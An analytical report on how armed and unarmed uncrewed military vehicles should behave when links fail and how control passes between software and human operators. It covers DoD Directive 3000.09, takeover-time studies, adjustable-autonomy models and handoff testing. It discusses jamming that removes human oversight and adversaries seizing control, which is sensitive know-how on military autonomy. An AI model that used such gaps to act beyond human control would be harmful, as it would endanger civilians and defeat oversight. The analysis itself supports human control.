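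The U.S. Department of Defense now relies on its more general rule that a weapon unable to stay within its intended limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Without a communications link, such a weapon can't get that input, so it must end the engagement. But losing the link doesn't by itself mean a weapon can't stay within its limits.

Suppose the patrol's armed uncrewed aircraft loses its link just after an officer approves an attack on the boat. Under the directive, it may still attack that boat but not a second boat that comes to help. If the operator had selected a flotilla of five boats, the aircraft could attack any of the five but not a sixth of the same model.

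The operator's selection becomes less reliable if the aircraft loses sight of the boat. At 20 knots, the boat could be anywhere within 1.7 nautical miles after five minutes, an area of about 9 square nautical miles. After 30 minutes, the radius is 10 nautical miles and the area about 314 square nautical miles. If there is one similar boat for every 50 square nautical miles, the first area contains an average of 0.2 other similar boats and the second more than six. An approval that was safe when the officer gave it can therefore become unsafe, because the aircraft may have to guess which boat is the target.

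The rules are less clear for operator-supervised weapons. Scharre points out that the 2012 exemption from senior review required people to be with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 version also exempts some weapons located away from the ship or base they defend. A missile launcher on an uncrewed vessel could defend a warship while operators supervised it over a data link, and if the link failed, nobody could stop the launcher.

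The directive's definitions suggest that such a launcher should stop by itself. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement even "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the department lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of failure. This stricter reading fits the text better, although a developer could argue that the weapon was designed for supervision and that no design can guarantee a link. The department should have stated the requirement outright. It could do so in the revision that Donald Trump ordered in June 2026, though Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* warns that the revision could radically change the American approach.

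### Commanders who are cut off

Human subordinates lose contact too, and the Air Force rewrote its doctrine partly for that reason. For more than 45 years its main principle was "centralized control, decentralized execution". In 2021 it adopted "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution", which, according to the Mitchell Institute (2023), separated the authorities of command from the function of control. FlightGlobal links the change to the prospect of jammed communications.

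A commander explains the purpose of an operation and delegates authority before contact fails. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* calls for training airmen to carry out missions when they are isolated from higher-level decision makers. The service expects that subordinates who share an understanding of the situation can decide well "even if they have lost contact with higher echelons", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

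Losing contact doesn't give anyone new powers. Subordinates may not make decisions "outside of their commander's legal authorities", according to Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023). An airborne controller who loses contact with every headquarters may keep directing a search, but may order satellite jamming only if the space commander delegated that authority beforehand.

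The "conditions-based" authorities in Niewood and colleagues' MITRE proposal are one way to delegate a power beforehand, but an enemy may be able to create the condition. If a captain may retask a drone after ten minutes of silence from headquarters, an enemy with a jammer can control when the captain gains that power, though the captain might at least question the timing of the silence.

Software can follow the written part of such a delegation. It can count ten minutes, stay inside an area and work through a list of priorities. The form of delegation that suits it best is the conditional list, which the Air Force dislikes using with people.

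The rest relies on human judgment. According to DVIDS, a military media service, General Charles Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff, told leaders to push decisions to the "lowest competent, capable level". A commander who has watched a lieutenant deal with several surprises has some idea how the lieutenant will handle another. But a vessel's success in 500 ordinary patrols is much weaker evidence of what its software will do in a situation its designers never considered.

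A lieutenant ordered to shadow a boat will rescue the crew if it starts sinking, even if the order didn't mention sinking. People can also use less authority than they have. An officer with permission to fire may hold back because something about the target looks odd, but software will hold back only if someone has defined "odd" in terms it can measure.

Under the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, people would monitor future AI systems that start actions themselves. Remote monitoring needs a communications link, so jamming could remove the human from the loop. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't supply them, NDTV reports. Those guidelines would have to specify what the system does when nobody can monitor it.

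### The case for inaction, and against it

The simplest rule is that an armed machine may not fire while its link is down. Nobody has to guess whether an old approval still applies, and the machine can't start an unapproved attack during the outage. The rule also keeps software from treating an ordinary fault as an attack. Suppose a ship's links fail 52 times in a month, 50 times because of weather or equipment and twice because an enemy is about to strike. Software that treated every failure as the start of an attack would be wrong 96 percent of the time.

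But if defences always stop when their links fail, an enemy can disable them by jamming. Without permission to fire, the launcher on the uncrewed vessel would do nothing as missiles approached the warship. If the ship depended on that launcher, 300 people could die.

The Mitchell Institute (2024) warned in a podcast that relying too much on central control could lead to inaction and paralysis, and cause the Air Force to lose air campaigns. It was arguing for trusting airmen to act on their commander's intent. Inaction can do harm, but it doesn't follow that software should have the same latitude, because software lacks the judgment that makes it reasonable to trust airmen.

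Letting the machine fire when the link is down can also reward jamming. An enemy could cut the link and then steer a fishing boat or divert an airliner towards the launcher, hoping the machine would kill civilians while nobody could stop it.

When communications fail, the better default is for an AI system not to attack. The case for letting it keep firing is stronger in defence against fast missiles, but only for a few minutes, over a small area, and against targets that could not be mistaken for an airliner or boat. Even then, the weapon would fall outside the stricter reading of the directive, so it should need senior approval. Keeping the ship's essential defences on board would be better still, because the crew can operate them there without a radio link.

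### Lost-link orders for the patrol

The patrol's commander might add these instructions, again with invented figures:

| Machine | When the link fails | If it stays down | Must not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed aircraft | Search for five more minutes and record the video | Circle at an assigned height for 15 minutes, then fly home | Leave the search area except by the agreed route |
| Uncrewed vessel | Follow the boat from 1,000 metres for ten minutes | Go to a meeting point outside the shipping lane, with its lights on | Approach the boat |
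| Armed uncrewed aircraft | Lock its weapon at once | Circle at a different height for 15 minutes, then fly home | Fire under an earlier approval |
| Warship's defences | Carry on, because the crew are aboard | Follow the captain's orders within the rules of engagement | Extend automatic fire without a new order from the captain |

The armed aircraft's instruction is stricter than the directive, which would allow the aircraft to attack a boat that an operator had already selected. The commander can accept this restriction because the warship has its own defences. If the warship were out of range and the boat were closing on an undefended ferry, locking the weapon would be much more dangerous.

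The vessel also needs planned responses to events it would normally refer to its operator. If the boat turns towards the warship, the vessel could fire a flare that the ship's lookouts can see. If the boat sends a distress signal, the vessel could stay nearby and repeat the call on the standard maritime distress channel. Both responses work without the lost link, but someone has to plan them before the patrol leaves.

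### When the link comes back

Reconnection can be more dangerous than the outage, because people and machines resume work with different ideas of what has happened.

Suppose an officer approves an attack on the boat at 14:00, valid for ten minutes. The link fails at 14:04 and returns at 14:15. If the armed aircraft's software counts only the minutes when it was connected, the approval still has six minutes left. The software unlocks the weapon and the aircraft attacks, although sailors from the warship boarded the boat at 14:12. Locking the weapon should therefore cancel the approval, so that the officer has to give a new one. The aircraft also needs a clock that doesn't depend on satellite navigation, since an enemy may be jamming the signals that many systems use to keep time.

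Orders and reports can also cross in transit. At 14:06, while the link is down, the uncrewed vessel's operator orders it to leave the boat and return. A minute later, the vessel's software prepares a report that the boat has turned towards the warship. Both messages arrive when the link returns at 14:15. The vessel follows the order and turns for home, although the report has now shown the operator that it should have stayed.

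Each order could include the time it was sent and the latest report its sender had seen. If a movement order was based on an outdated report, the vessel would wait for the operator to confirm it before obeying. Weapons need a different rule. A weapon should accept an order to cease fire however old it is, because obeying one late seldom does harm. It should reject an order to fire once that order has expired, because obeying it late can be disastrous.

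Two stations may also claim the same vehicle. During the outage, the airborne controller tries to reach the uncrewed aircraft by radio, while the shore crew try by satellite and get through first. Under the NATO draft, a station that breaks its connection gives up control, so the aircraft may accept the shore crew's request. If the airborne console still shows the status from before the outage, the controller will believe the aircraft is ignoring commands.

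A time limit on control can prevent this. The airborne console could give up control after five minutes without a reply, and the aircraft could refuse other stations until it had received nothing from that console for five minutes and ten seconds. The extra ten seconds allow for clocks that run at slightly different speeds. The shore crew would have to wait, but the two crews wouldn't both think they had control. Whichever crew reconnected would then go through the usual handoff steps, starting with a check of the aircraft's settings.

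The third claimant could be the enemy who caused the outage. In 2012 the department required measures against "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for later deleting those words from one of the main requirements. An official said the change was for technical accuracy. The current directive still requires cybersecurity suited to the danger of unauthorized interference. The patrol aircraft should therefore verify a station's identity cryptographically before accepting a request, even if that station is the first to call after 20 minutes of silence.

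## How a person takes control back

When the link to an uncrewed vessel returns, its operator can steer again at once but needs longer to learn what has changed. The same problem arises even when the link never drops, whenever software hands back a job that a person has only been watching.

### Why watching is harder than steering

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and step in when it fails. She argues from earlier research rather than from an experiment.

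The job gets harder partly because skills fade. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Someone who has only watched for months may have become inexperienced again. When the alarm sounds, something is probably wrong, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary running. An out-of-practice operator may also be unable to tell a fault from the effects of their own clumsy corrections.

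Even a highly motivated person also can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, and the patrol lasts six hours. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a damaged rudder pulls the vessel to port, the autopilot steers to starboard, and the operator sees a straight course until the rudder can't turn any further.

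Finally, the person returns without knowing how the situation arose. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and studied what people did after it failed. Poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening, was associated with slower decisions. The researchers thought people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from actively working on the task to passively receiving results. The amount of control people kept made a major difference to how much awareness they lost.

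That is an argument for giving the vessel's operator something to do, such as choosing between courses that the software proposes. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such intermediate arrangements. But these arrangements can add work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

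Her suggestions include a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. A simulator can't rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need general strategies for working out what is wrong. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of published cases, found that the ironies have lasted even though the technology has become faster and more reliable.

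### How long a takeover takes

Most of the figures below come from cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over from such cars. It measures takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect from a small turn of the wheel or from the brake pedal passing 10 percent of its travel. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* instead divides the takeover into two stages at the moment the driver presses a button to accept control.

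| Evidence | What researchers measured | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 cases from published studies, in the review by Liang and colleagues | Mean takeover time | 0.69 to 19.79 seconds | 2.72 seconds |
| 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, in the same review | Mean takeover time for each manufacturer | 0.83 to 3.10 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| Visibility experiment | Reaction time, up to pressing the button | 1.95 to 5.55 seconds | 3.12 seconds |
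| Visibility experiment, 540 samples | From pressing the button to regaining control | 0.05 to 21.20 seconds | 3.89 seconds |

Average takeover times are a poor basis for design because most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take much longer, and a system that allows only the average time fails the slow ones. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. A designer therefore needs to know about the slowest drivers in particular.

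*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared mean takeover times from 129 studies using three methods. In all three, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practiced in the same experiment, and when they could hear or feel the request. Drivers who were holding a device or looking at something else took longer. The paper found no consistent effect of age.

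*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers reacted faster in urgent scenarios, but the quicker drivers handled the car more roughly and took over less well. The whole takeover, including recovery, lasted longer in those scenarios. An operator who takes the vessel's controls within two seconds may likewise steer it into the boat.

The length of the warning matters too. Experiments cited in *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance* gave drivers five to eight seconds' warning, and researchers still disagree about the best length. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two real cars warned their drivers only about half a second before leaving their lane. But drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose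 predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer, but they based this idea on a comparison of studies and have not yet shown that it works.

These times don't apply directly to the patrol. A driver sits in the car, can see the road and usually has to steer or brake. The vessel's operator sees the water through cameras, perhaps with a delay, and may have been busy with a different vehicle. Before deciding whether the warship should fire, an officer also has to work out what the boat is doing, which rules apply and who may approve the shot. Driving studies count a press of the brake pedal as the end of a takeover, but an officer's first keystroke is little evidence that the officer has taken control. Even driving results can differ substantially between simulators and real cars.

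The causes of slow takeovers probably transfer better than the times do. The patrol's alarms should make a sound, and its operators should practise takeovers. Its commander should measure how long the operators take to make their first adequate action on their own consoles, then plan for the slow responses. If the scene is complicated, that time could be closer to Bainbridge's 15 minutes than to a driver's three seconds, though her figure describes a habit, not a measured minimum.

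### How many vehicles one person can direct

Robotics researchers call the number of vehicles one person can direct fan-out. A simple estimate of it is the time a vehicle can run alone divided by the time each intervention takes, plus one. If each vehicle can run alone for ten minutes and each intervention takes two, fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. After dealing with one vehicle, the operator spends two minutes on each of the other five and returns to the first just as its ten minutes run out.

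The estimate leaves out the time an operator needs to understand each new situation. If that takes an extra minute, each intervention takes three minutes and the estimate falls to 4.3, or four vehicles in practice. The loss of awareness described above therefore reduces the number of vehicles an operator can handle as well as the quality of each takeover.

It also assumes that the vehicles take turns. Suppose instead that they need help at random, still after an average of ten minutes alone, and that interventions vary randomly in length, averaging two minutes. In a standard queueing model, a vehicle in a group of six then waits an average of 2.8 minutes before the operator starts helping it. In a group of three, the average wait is about 45 seconds. If the patrol's vessel turned towards the boat from 500 metres away, it could hit the boat in 44 seconds, so even three vehicles may be too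 many unless the vessel can keep itself safe while it waits. As with the approval queue, the average is also a poor guide to the worst moment, because one event, such as the boat opening fire, could set off every alarm at once.

### A planned sequence of transfers

A vehicle that needs a decision must either wait for its operator or decide by itself. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, argue that a single transfer of control is often the wrong plan. They learned this from the Friday software assistants, which managed meetings for a research group.

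At first, a Friday that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for a reply, even while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The researchers then let it act after five minutes without a reply. After one such timeout, a Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Their solution was to plan a sequence of transfers in advance. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". A sequence can also include a step that extends the deadline, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. Comparing sequences requires knowing how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how the harm from waiting grows, and how much harm extending the deadline would do.

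Suppose the boat stops and the vessel asks its operator whether to move closer. These figures are invented:

- The operator's decision is worth 10 and the software's is worth 6.
- The operator replies at a rate of 0.2 a minute, so the average reply takes five minutes.
- At minute *t*, waiting costs 0.1*t* a minute.

Waiting another minute gives roughly a 0.2 chance of gaining 4, the difference in value between the two decisions, so the expected gain is about 0.8. Waiting is worthwhile while this gain exceeds 0.1*t*, which is until minute 8. If the operator hasn't replied by then, the software should decide.

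If the software waits until minute *T*, the expected value of the whole plan is:

10 − 4e^(−0.2*T*) − 2.5[1 − (1 + 0.2*T*)e^(−0.2*T*)]

The second term is the loss from cases in which the software ends up deciding, and the last term is the expected cost of waiting. The formula gives these results:

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The software decides at once | 6.0 |
| Ask, and let the software decide after 5 minutes | 7.9 |
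| Ask, and let the software decide after 8 minutes | 8.0 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 7.5 |

The best plan depends on each minute of waiting carrying a larger penalty than the last. If the penalty were always 0.5 a minute, another minute would always be worth it and the software should never take the decision back. If it were always 0.9, the software should decide at once. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that when the penalty for waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that has handed a decision to a person should leave it there.

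The quality of the operator's decision matters just as much. If the operator has been watching another vehicle and can only make a decision worth 7, waiting for that decision is worthwhile only until minute 2. This is a problem if a distracted operator is meant to be the safeguard. The operator's decision would improve with a few minutes of study. The full model can account for this, but someone has to measure how fast the decision improves.

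### When the machine must hold

If the software may not decide at all, as with the armed aircraft in the patrol's lost-link orders, it has to hold until the operator replies, and the expected value is 7.5 instead of 8.0. That looks like a small loss for keeping the decision with a person.

The loss from forbidding a vessel to decide alone rises steeply as the operator becomes harder to reach. If the operator takes ten minutes to reply on average, a vessel that may decide alone should wait four minutes for a reply, which gives an expected value of 6.7. A vessel that must hold until the operator replies has an expected value of zero, because the average loss from the delay equals the value of the operator's decision. Anyone who forbids a machine to act therefore needs to provide a backup operator or keep the losses from holding small.

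A step that gives the operator more time can do the second. Suppose the vessel backs away from the boat at minute 8. This loses 1 unit of value because its cameras see less, but it reduces the loss from waiting to what it was at the start. The expected value of asking, backing away once and then waiting for the operator is 8.1, slightly higher than that of letting the software decide at minute 8.

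Holding is also the safer choice if nobody is sure that the software's decision is worth 6. At minute 8, further waiting will lose an average of 6.5, so holding for the operator's decision is still worth 3.5. If the software's decision is worth less than 3.5, the ban improves the result. With a weapon, one rare mistake could push the true value far below zero, and a commander may not discover this until the mistake happens.

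Friday's users could impose their own bans, such as forbidding it to move meetings to lunchtime. The planner put these bans ahead of every other goal and avoided steps that might later leave it with no permitted action. A vessel with such a planner, forbidden to approach the boat or leave its area of sea, would stay out of corners where the boat could trap it.

The system ran for ten users between June and December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings, a longer trial with real people than many such models get. But a wrongly cancelled meeting is a minor nuisance, and the planner assumed that any answer from a user was correct. Average reply times ranged from five minutes at a desk to an hour on a handheld device. A commander would need separate reply-time figures for an operator at the console, one on a break and one already dealing with another alarm.

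### Counting the cost of a switch

The worked example penalizes delay but not the effort of switching. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) describes a method called Flip-Team, which includes penalties for running the vehicle under each controller and for changing controllers. The US Air Force's research office partly funded the paper.

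At every step, either the human or the software has control. If the human has it, control passes to the software only when both agree. If the software has it and requests a handoff, the human can always take over. If the human tries to take over without such a request, the attempt succeeds with probability *p*.

Let *h* be the burden a takeover attempt places on the human, such as the effort of switching attention, let *a* be the software's burden from taking part in a handoff, and let *p* be the probability that a lone attempt succeeds. Trying to take over alone is worthwhile only if human control would save at least *h*/*p*. Once the saving exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*), having the software cooperate is better than trying alone, because it makes the transfer certain. With *h* = 0.3, *a* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.7, a lone override is best for savings between about 0.43 and 0.67. At *p* = 0.3, it is not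 the best choice for any saving. A lone override can be best only when *p* is above *h*/(*h* + *a*), which is 0.6 here. Below that, the researchers advise designers not to rely on an override and to consider alerting the operator.

Banik and Hovakimyan describe *p* as the person's inclination to intervene, but in their equations it is the chance that an attempt succeeds after the person has decided to make it. They estimate *p* by counting how often people choose to intervene. An operator who rarely intervenes because the software is doing well would get a low *p*, even if every attempt succeeded.

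The test of Flip-Team used a simulated drone descending to a set height, in 1,000 runs with different starting conditions. The "human" was another control program, which corrected errors faster but had a higher operating cost. Flip-Team had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant software control. A simpler rule, which called the human whenever the drone was too far from its target, averaged 55.3. If this result holds outside the simulation, it is a reason to avoid alarms that summon a person for every large error.

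The savings are 6 and 11 percent, but the paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47 percent without explaining the difference. The smaller figures are more credible because they match the reported costs. Each simulated flight lasted only three seconds, about as long as drivers need to respond to a single request, yet control changed hands an average of 1.8 times per flight. The method was given *p* in advance, and its switching costs fell as the drone neared its target, although the effort a person needs to take over might not. The test shows that the mathematics can find a lower-cost pattern of switching when its assumptions hold, but it is weak evidence that a real operator could follow that pattern.

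### What remains unsolved

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on people working with AI agents and lists five open problems. Agents still have an uncertain understanding of people, manage authority and commitments poorly, and lack good ways to handle disagreement. People trust agents too much or too little, and people and agents don't learn enough from each other. The survey covers AI agents in general, and its main example is a personal assistant that manages a calendar.

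The problem of authority is the one most like the patrol's. People tend to be much clearer about the result they want from an agent than about what it may decide along the way. During a long task, the agent has to choose when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand over control, even though replies take time and some of its actions may already be under way. Asking more often only partly helps, because repeated requests burden people, and a request is useless if the person lacks the time, knowledge or expertise to judge it.

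Mirsky and colleagues think that transfer-of-control models like the one behind Friday could help with modern agents. The models would have to cover uncertain results from software tools, irreversible actions, and changes in the agent's permissions and in whether a person is available. An agent built on a language model could also misread its instructions. If it took "stay with the boat" to mean "stay close to the boat", even a perfect calculation of when to ask its operator would be based on the wrong task.

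The survey also calls for studies that follow people and agents over time and measure whether the people keep their skills. Simulated partners can reveal some failures, but they can't show how real people learn or come to trust a system. For the patrol, such a study would test the same operators again after months of uneventful watches, when Bainbridge would expect them to perform worst.

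## Testing a handoff and reconstructing it afterwards

Before the patrol starts, its commander needs evidence that handoffs will work with the patrol's own crews, consoles and links. Watching one rested crew pass a vessel to another over a perfect connection provides very little evidence, because handoffs are more likely to fail when someone is tired, a message goes missing or two people want the same vehicle.

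### Four acceptance tests

A system has to pass its acceptance tests before anyone relies on it. A handoff needs at least four, shown here with an invented time limit:

| What must be true | Test | The handoff fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver knows it has control | Pause at random moments and ask both crews which console the vehicle obeys | Either answer differs from the vehicle's own log |
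| The settings match | Secretly change one lever, altitude reference or mode on the receiving console | The vehicle takes on the wrong setting |
| The person can act in time | Start an emergency just after the grant and time the first adequate action | It takes more than 40 seconds |
| Refusal or silence leads to the planned default | Have the receiver refuse, ignore the request or answer just too late | The vehicle does anything else, or obeys two consoles |

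A late answer is the hardest case for the software. If an offer expires after 30 seconds and the receiver accepts at 30.2 seconds, the shore console may already have withdrawn the offer while the airborne console shows that the acceptance went through.

Testers should repeat all four under bad conditions. They can run some trials in the fifth hour of a dull night watch. They can delay or duplicate messages, or cut the link after each of the handoff's six steps. They can have two consoles request the same aircraft in the same second, or have three vehicles call one operator at once.

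The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls surveys "often the only means" of doing so. When testing a handoff, testers also need to time operators' responses, because an operator who never noticed an alarm can't report missing it in a survey.

### What 300 clean handoffs prove

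If a handoff fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When they all succeed, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/*n*. After 300 handoffs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 handoffs without a failure, or 1,000 hours of testing at 20 minutes each. If one trial fails, testers need about 473 trials in total, instead of 300, to support the 1 percent bound.

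If each handoff has an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 4.9 percent over five handoffs and 59 percent over the 89 watch changes of a 30-day vessel mission. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent per handoff, the chance over the same mission is 8.5 percent.

The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions the testers tried. Six points where the link can fail, four kinds of link fault, rested or tired crews, and one, two or three simultaneous requests make 144 combinations. Three hundred trials cover each combination about twice, which proves little about any one of them.

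All these figures assume that the trials are independent, and shared software and crews break that assumption. Suppose a fault occurs only on days when the satellite is low in the sky, and testers run 30 handoffs a day for ten days without seeing it. For this fault they have a sample of ten days, not 300 independent handoffs, so at 95 percent confidence the bad days could still be as many as 26 percent of all days.

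A shared cause can also make backups useless. If two operators each miss 1 percent of alarms independently, both will miss the same alarm once in 10,000, but if all their misses happen because the same software failed to sound the alarm, both will miss it once in 100. Failures can also be linked through the crew, since a crew that has just struggled through a bad handoff may be distracted during the next.

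### When an update voids the trials

Trials of one software version are evidence about the next only if the change couldn't have affected the handoff. It is hard to be sure of this, because an update to the map display, for example, might change the default altitude reference. Thirty trials of the new version would have a 96 percent chance of revealing a fault that affects one handoff in ten, but only a 26 percent chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred. Automated tests can run thousands of simulated handoffs overnight, but they include operator fatigue only if someone has modelled it.

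The military can field new versions of a system faster than it tests them, as with the Navy's MQ-4C Triton, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft. The Navy declared one configuration ready for initial use in July 2023 and has since fielded five more. DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton* reports that the Navy had not done operational testing of the effectiveness or suitability of any of the five. DOT&E doesn't mention a handoff failure, but it would be unsafe to assume that results from the 2023 configuration apply to the later ones.

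Command software changes even faster. The Air Force judged one release of its air operations centre software effective with limitations but not suitable, and a later release both effective and suitable. "Suitable" includes reliability, safety and training, among other things. Meanwhile, it kept deploying parts of the replacement software, Block 20, without operational testing, because it wanted to delay testing until they were mature. Staff who plan real missions with immature software are in effect testing it, although the delay makes sense for a prototype. For several years, DOT&E has also asked the Air Force to collect reliability data on these systems.

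The Air Force did better with the cloud software that is replacing an older system for defending North American airspace. Operational testers observed eight quarterly releases before formally assessing the ninth in September 2025. The assessment was a year late because the software wasn't ready.

### What the directive and the memorandum require

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which also sets the senior reviews, requires developers to verify and validate a weapon system's hardware and software. This roughly means checking that the system meets its specification and suits its purpose. Developmental tests must examine the design, and operational tests must examine realistic use. The tests must include adaptive adversaries, cyberattacks, and a search for unanticipated behaviour. Training must teach operators the system's limits under realistic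 conditions, and the services must review the training periodically.

The directive sets no separate test for handoffs, but its rules for software changes suit them well. A "state transition matrix" in the directive describes how a system can move from one operating state to another. A handoff is a series of such moves, from requested to cleared to matched and so on. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. DOT&E can order extra tests of each new state, and a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. An update that let the airborne controller skip the matching step would change the matrix.

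Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI system to correct unintended behaviour. Each correction may require new trials. None of these requirements apply to the patrol's unarmed aircraft and vessel.

In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House gave the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to send two presidential advisers standard methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI. The defense secretary was to work through the director of the National Security Agency. Some of the methods may be classified. The White House also wants an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

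The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". For a handoff, that definition needs a time limit. Without one, an operator who takes two minutes to correct the vessel's course has controllability, even if the vessel hits the boat after 44 seconds.

### The dispute over shorter tests

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to DOT&E in May 2025, when it had 94 staff. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

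*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the effects of the staff cuts at DOT&E. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025, and its remaining staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, unfamiliar ones, or both. They thought the cuts raised the risk of delivering weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls", and feared that the services would use a fast acquisition route to avoid some tests. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be tested on any route, but DOT&E directs much of the retesting after software changes and now has fewer people to do so. GAO suggested considering whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee programmes on the fast route.

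DOT&E staff had an interest in criticizing the cuts, but they were also best placed to see what went unchecked. DOT&E rated 16 of 26 tests adequate in fiscal 2025, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. That share is weak evidence of the cuts' effect, because the cuts came two-thirds of the way through the year. DOT&E also found only 3 of 13 systems suitable, compared with 48 percent over the previous nine years, but 13 systems are too few to establish a decline.

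In an August letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) called the cuts "costly and reckless". According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross also asked why Hegseth had classified test reports that used to be unclassified. Gallego had asked in June what would offset the risks if the revised directive compressed testing.

The Pentagon has good reason to change how it tests. DOT&E itself wants to merge the separate test stages run by contractors, developers and operational testers, partly because faults are cheaper to fix early. In another review, GAO recommended involving testers earlier and testing in repeated rounds with user input. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

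The Department of War's new counter-drone policy tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the release *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. This is reasonable if "configuration" includes the consoles and software at both ends of a handoff. But an official who refuses a request must document the reasons, and the release mentions no such duty for approvals, so approving is easier.

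The people who decide what to test may also be under pressure to field systems quickly. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), the Pentagon's unmanned systems office, which is preparing the Autonomous Warfare Command, can influence testing priorities and is also developing a purchasing process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding.

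Neither side defends duplicate tests, so a shorter programme should be judged by whether it still includes trials with the real crew and console. The MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker aircraft for carriers, shows the risk of leaving them out. In 2022, the Navy decided to base its production decision on flights of a prototype, which Boeing had flown from its own ground station. The fleet will use a station with Lockheed Martin consoles. DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* rejects the prototype evidence as inadequate, partly because of this difference. Handoffs at the Boeing station would have revealed little about mismatched settings on the fleet's consoles.

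The Navy approved limited production of the MQ-25 in May 2026, a month after a developmental model first flew, and expects flight tests to continue until the end of fiscal 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray*. Approving limited production doesn't put the aircraft into operational use, so the Navy still has time to test the handoffs properly.

### What the record must hold

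If a handoff goes wrong, investigators have to establish who had authority at each second. The vehicle and both consoles should each keep a record, so that a crash or a frozen screen doesn't destroy the only copy:

| Entry | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Every request, refusal, grant and release | To trace who could direct the vehicle |
| Name of the person at each console | NATO's messages identify only the station |
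| What each display showed and which alarms sounded | To learn what the operator could have known |
| Delegated limits in force, and who approved them | To tell a permitted act from an excess of authority |
| Commands sent, received and carried out | To find lost, late or conflicting orders |
| Software versions and settings | To match the accident to earlier trials |
| Each clock's error | To put events in the right order |

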